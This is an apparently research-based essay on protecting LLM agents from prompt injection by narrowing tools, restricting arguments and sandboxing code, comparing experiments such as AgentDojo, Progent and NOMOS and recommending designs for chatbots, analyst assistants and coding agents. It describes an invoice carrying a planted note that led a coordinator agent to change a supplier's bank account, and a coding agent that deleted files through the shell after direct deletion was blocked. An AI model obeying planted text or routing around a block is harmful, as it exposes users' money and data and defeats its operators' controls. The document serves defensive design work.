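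For web requests, the developer can replace the address with a named destination. OWASP's weather plugin, for example, could take a city and keep the base URL in its handler. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes a more general version from the network company Cloudflare. The agent's code has no internet access, but it receives objects that each connect to one service, and the access keys stay outside the code. They argue that this is clearer than filtering network traffic, where the operator has to work out which requests are legitimate and the model has to predict which ones the filter will block.

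OWASP's fallback for applications that have to accept free text was a second layer that parses the text into typed calls. If an employee types "orders to France over £50", the layer turns this into a call to `count_orders` with two filters, and the handler checks both. The parser can be ordinary code or another model. An attacker might fool a model, but the worst result is a different valid call, because the layer can't produce anything else.

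### Narrowing what the model reads

Typed parameters don't limit what a tool returns, so Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested a way to narrow the results as well. The experiment used five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent read the suppliers' emails, others checked invoices and made payments, and a coordinator kept the bank's list of payees.

Alhindi sent the team a genuine-looking invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7. The attacker received no money in the test because the team had approved each invoice with the old account on file, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. A tool that pays only listed recipients therefore gives little protection if planted text can lead the agent to edit the list.

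Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program with no model. It parses each email and returns only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached any agent, and no account changed. This works because the team needs only a few fixed fields. A team that had to summarise customers' letters would need the text itself.

The same experiment offers a way to check tools in combination. It starts from Meta's "Rule of Two", which is close to Willison's three conditions: an agent should not combine untrusted input (U), private data (P) and the power to change something or send something out (C). Alhindi extends the rule to a team by tracing which agents pass text to which. If R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the set that private data can reach, then

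```
the team is unsafe if some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) has property C
```

Each of the five agents followed the rule when assessed alone, but four broke it once Alhindi counted the text they received from each other. Reviewing each agent's tools separately would have missed the problem.

### The SQL agent in *Design Patterns*

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares the usefulness and security of possible designs for ten applications. The comparison is based on reasoning about the designs, without measuring either quality.

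In the strictest pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, which can include SQL queries with blanks to fill in. It never sees the results, so text planted in them can't influence it. But they think this design would lose most of the benefit of using a model for an assistant that organises files on a computer, since the user wants it to recognise, say, which documents are about tax. They also point out that a short list of commands isn't necessarily safe, because an agent limited to finding and moving files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

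Their SQL agent answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. The model still writes its own SQL rather than choosing from fixed queries, but it writes both the query and the analysis code before seeing any data. The database then runs the query and the code processes the rows, so no model reads them. This would probably have stopped the attack that used a fake job posting on Pedro and colleagues' site, because code would have listed the jobs without a model reading them.

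The agent becomes less capable, because the model can't look at a result, notice that something is missing and write a better query. The design deals with planted text, but a malicious user can still type instructions directly. The tool is also still open-ended and its SQL runs with all the database account's permissions, so the account needs the same restrictions as before.

### Experiments that restrict tools or arguments

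Several experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated bank, office, chat service or travel agency. The benchmark plants an attacker's instruction in data that the agent's tools return, then scores whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

AgentDojo's tools are already typed functions, such as `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount. So the experiments tested removing tools or limiting their arguments, but not replacing `run_query` with `count_late_orders`. Both kinds of change shrink the set of accepted calls in the formula for a tool's reach. Replacing arbitrary SQL with a typed function removes far more calls than any of these experiments did, and probably reduces usefulness more.

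Alhindi's second experiment isolates the effect best. In it, seL4, a small operating system kernel, refused all calls except those to functions that AgentDojo's own solution to the task uses. The model, the prompt and the list of functions shown to the model stayed the same. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks instead of 68%. That drop isn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real drop of this size.

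The 7% depends partly on the model, GPT-4o mini, which didn't always carry out the attack properly. So Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that makes every call the attacker needs. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available, and in 67 (27%) with only the necessary ones. The 27% is a better measure of what an attacker can reach through the remaining tools, because it doesn't depend on the model making mistakes.

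All the attacks that got through used only functions the task required. In the runs with the real model, about half of these attacks made the agent send money to the attacker with `send_money`, which it needed to pay a bill. Removing whole tools can't prevent this, so the developer has to restrict which recipients `send_money` accepts.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do restrict arguments. Their software checks every call against a list of rules, such as one that allows chat messages only to Alice, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Another program then compares the two sets of rules. If A is the set of calls the current rules allow and A′ the set under the new ones, then

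```
A′ ⊆ A       the change takes effect automatically
otherwise    the change needs approval
```

Planted text might lead the model to propose a looser rule, but that rule would need approval. Shi, He and colleagues granted every approval request automatically, to imitate a careless user. Even so, only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 3.9% instead of 70.3%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have little to do.

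These results combine narrowing with rules that a model writes and revises, and they depend heavily on the quality of those rules. On ASB, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and rules written by people reduced their success rate to 0%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing such rules by hand is error-prone and that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text answers.

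*NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. In 288 attack runs, no injection succeeded, compared with 46.5% against the undefended agent. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points, a difference of four runs out of only 48.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes beyond narrowing by checking where a tool's arguments came from. As Alhindi describes it, a model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and an interpreter then tracks the source of each value. A policy can block a payment if the recipient's name came from an email but allow the same payment if the user typed the name. According to Shi, He and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

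Researchers disagree about how much usefulness an agent loses when whole tools are removed. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model selects the tools relevant to the request before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the defence's results from published logs and found no loss of usefulness. *NOMOS* reports a loss more than twice as large as the loss from its own checks.

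| Experiment | What it restricts | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Does it isolate narrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | whole tools, following the benchmark's solution | 48% to 7% | 68% to 58% | yes |
| Tool filter, in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | whole tools, chosen by a model | 6.5% with the filter | 67.1% to 69.7% | mostly |
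| Tool filter, in *NOMOS* | whole tools, chosen by a model | 46.5% to 11.8% | down by more than 16 points | mostly |
| *NOMOS* | calls, by written policy | 46.5% to none | down by 8.3 points | mostly |
| Shi, He and colleagues | tools and arguments, by rules a model revises | 39.9% to 1.0% | about the same | no |

The samples are small enough to explain some of the disagreement. The 69.7% figure has a confidence interval of 59% to 80%, so the filter could have lowered it by several points without a detectable difference. The results may also depend on which functions the model sees. Alhindi's agent saw functions it wasn't allowed to use, and some tasks failed when it tried one. Hiding those functions from the agent would prevent it from wasting steps on them.

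Most of these tests use fixed attacks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that attacks that adapt to the agent succeed more often. Adaptation should matter less for the 27% in Alhindi's scripted test, because the script already made every call an attacker could want.

### The case for open-ended tools

The main objection to narrow tools is still that analysts ask questions the developer didn't foresee. An OpenAI article about its own data agent includes a SQL statement of more than 180 lines that joins several tables and calculates monthly revenue by customer type. No reasonable set of filters would produce it. If the developer has to write a new tool for each new measure, the analyst has to wait and may well go back to asking a colleague.

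*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the shell as both the most useful and the most dangerous tool in a software company's coding agent. The team blocked direct file deletion in one tool, then found that the agent could still delete files through the shell. Narrow tools add no security if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

Fan and colleagues compared their agent, which has both typed tools and a shell, with a version that had only the shell, using four models on two coding benchmarks. Because both versions had a shell, the experiment measures usefulness, not safety. The typed tools helped models that were weak at writing shell commands. Models that were good at it worked effectively with the shell alone and cost much less to run that way, because they could combine several operations in one call. Models keep getting better at writing shell commands, so the performance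 argument for typed tools will probably weaken.

Narrow tools can still make agents more consistent. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) tested two open models five times on each of 72 coding tasks. Both models were more likely to complete a task in all five runs with small single-purpose tools than with a shell alone. They generally used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for, with Python-based tools. Someone running an unattended agent may care more about consistency than about cost.

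The other common objection is that tool definitions take up room in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, because most agents load every definition. Three companies have published figures on this, and all three sell products that benefit from the argument.

Vercel, which sells hosting and tools for developers, rebuilt an internal agent that answers questions about company data. According to Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, the old version had specialised tools for looking up tables, planning queries and checking syntax. The new one mostly uses a shell to read files that describe the data. It succeeded on all five test questions, up from four, and the average time fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4.

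Five questions is a very small sample, and one question accounts for much of the improvement. The old agent spent 724 seconds on that question before failing, while the new one took 141 seconds. Without it, the new agent is about 2.6 times as fast as the old one, instead of 3.5 times. The new design also runs on Vercel's own sandbox and software kit.

More importantly, the tools Vercel removed were there to help the model reason and had never limited what data the agent could reach. Both versions had a tool called `ExecuteSQL`, although the post describes the new agent as having a single tool. The agent's access is limited by the sandbox the shell runs in and, Vercel says in a separate presentation, by a read-only schema through which it queries the warehouse. The result is decent evidence against planning a strong model's work for it, but little evidence of how much limiting its access would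 hurt its performance.

In a post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes code to call its tools and loads only the definitions it needs, which reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The code can also pass results from one tool to another without sending them through the model. If an agent instead uses ordinary tool calls to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting between services, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic created MCP and sells models that write code, so it benefits if MCP can handle thousands of tools. But it also charges for tokens, and it acknowledges that running generated code requires security work that direct tool calls avoid.

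Willison (2025) reports in *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on that post, that he had already stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs worked better. This is one experienced developer's preference, though he does not sell sandboxing software.

Cloudflare's interface has more than 2,500 operations, and Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post with the same title as Varda and Pai's, estimates that describing them all as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's server instead offers two tools, one for searching the list of operations and one for running code that calls them, and describing both takes about 1,000 tokens. Varda and Pai add that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen far more code in training, which is plausible, but their post gives no measurements to support it. The code runs on Cloudflare's Workers platform,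 and Cloudflare's documentation still describes the feature as experimental and advises caution in production.

The 1.17 million tokens come to fewer than 470 per operation, so a support chatbot with ten narrow tools would use about 4,700 tokens, which current models can easily handle. Crowding is a serious problem for a company with thousands of operations, but it is hardly a reason for a small shop to give its chatbot `run_query`. Carey also mentions keeping the tools separate and having the agent search for the relevant ones and load only those, though somebody has to maintain the search.

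Letting an agent run code doesn't have to widen its access. In Varda and Pai's design, the code can affect the outside world only through the connected tools. If these are narrow, the code can combine and repeat calls, but only calls that the tools already accept. The handler's limits on totals matter more when the agent runs code, because a loop can make a thousand calls before the model sees a result. A sandbox also doesn't narrow an open-ended tool. One of the functions in Varda and Pai's example fetches any web address, so code in a sandbox with no internet access could still send requests through it.

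Cloudflare's newer server has a wider reach, because its code can call any operation that the user's access token permits. The user chooses those permissions when connecting. Carey still considers a full shell riskier than this kind of sandbox, which has no files or environment variables to leak.

### Three deployments compared

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different agents in mind. Vercel's employees query their own company's data, while Google's warning about production applies to agents that serve the public. Developers can usually choose a design by considering who can get text into the model's input, whose data the agent's credentials can access, and how predictable the requests are.

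Narrow tools are hardest to build for unpredictable requests, which attackers also exploit most easily. *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 23.2% for requests in between, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. Agents that handle open-ended requests therefore need the strongest limits on permissions.

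| Deployment | Who can put text before the model | Whose data the credentials reach | Predictability | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support chatbot | anyone | every customer's, unless the session limits it | high | narrow tools only |
| Internal analyst's assistant | employees, and customers whose text is in the data | the company's | low | SQL on restricted views, with narrow tools for regular reports |
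| Developer's coding agent | the developer, and anyone whose code or pages it reads | whatever the developer's accounts can reach | low | a shell in a sandbox, with narrow tools for actions outside it |

The case for narrow tools is strongest for a public support chatbot. Strangers type directly into it, but most of them want to know where their order is or how to return it. A few tools that take the customer's identity from the session would cover these requests, and the chatbot can pass anything unusual to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar view of a furniture shop's chatbot and suggest preventing it from accessing any other user's data during a session. They warn that a fixed list will block some legitimate requests. That seems acceptable when the alternative is letting strangers influence SQL that can reach every customer's records. Narrow tools won't stop the chatbot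 from saying something embarrassing, which they count as a separate risk.

I think usefulness justifies keeping `run_query` for the analyst's assistant, provided that the database enforces the limits, because a tool that can't answer new questions fails at its main purpose. The developer can connect it through an account that reads only suitable views, leaving out secrets and, where possible, text written by customers. The assistant shouldn't also have a tool that sends data outside the company. If analysts need to search customers' comments, the developer can use the design in which code processes the rows and no model reads them, at least for those tables.

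Narrow tools are still useful here for figures that people request every week. Once the finance team agrees on how to calculate monthly revenue, a predefined query gives everyone the same answer, whereas a model might write the calculation slightly differently each time. The log of past queries will show which are worth turning into tools.

A coding agent can't do much without running programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a stricter design, having a separate model convert outside documentation into a rigid description of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. This would remove most planted instructions, but also most of the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. For everyday programming, a shell in a sandbox is more practical.

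By contrast, actions with effects outside the sandbox, such as publishing a release or changing a live database, follow much the same steps each time. The developer can therefore offer a narrow tool for each that holds its own credentials and requires a person to confirm the action. The agent in the PocketOS case did not need a general access token to work on a test system.

The right design depends on the job more than on the type of agent. Cline's bug-sorting agent could run shell commands like any coding agent, but it read reports written by strangers, and sorting reports is predictable work. It probably needed only one tool to read a report and another to label it.
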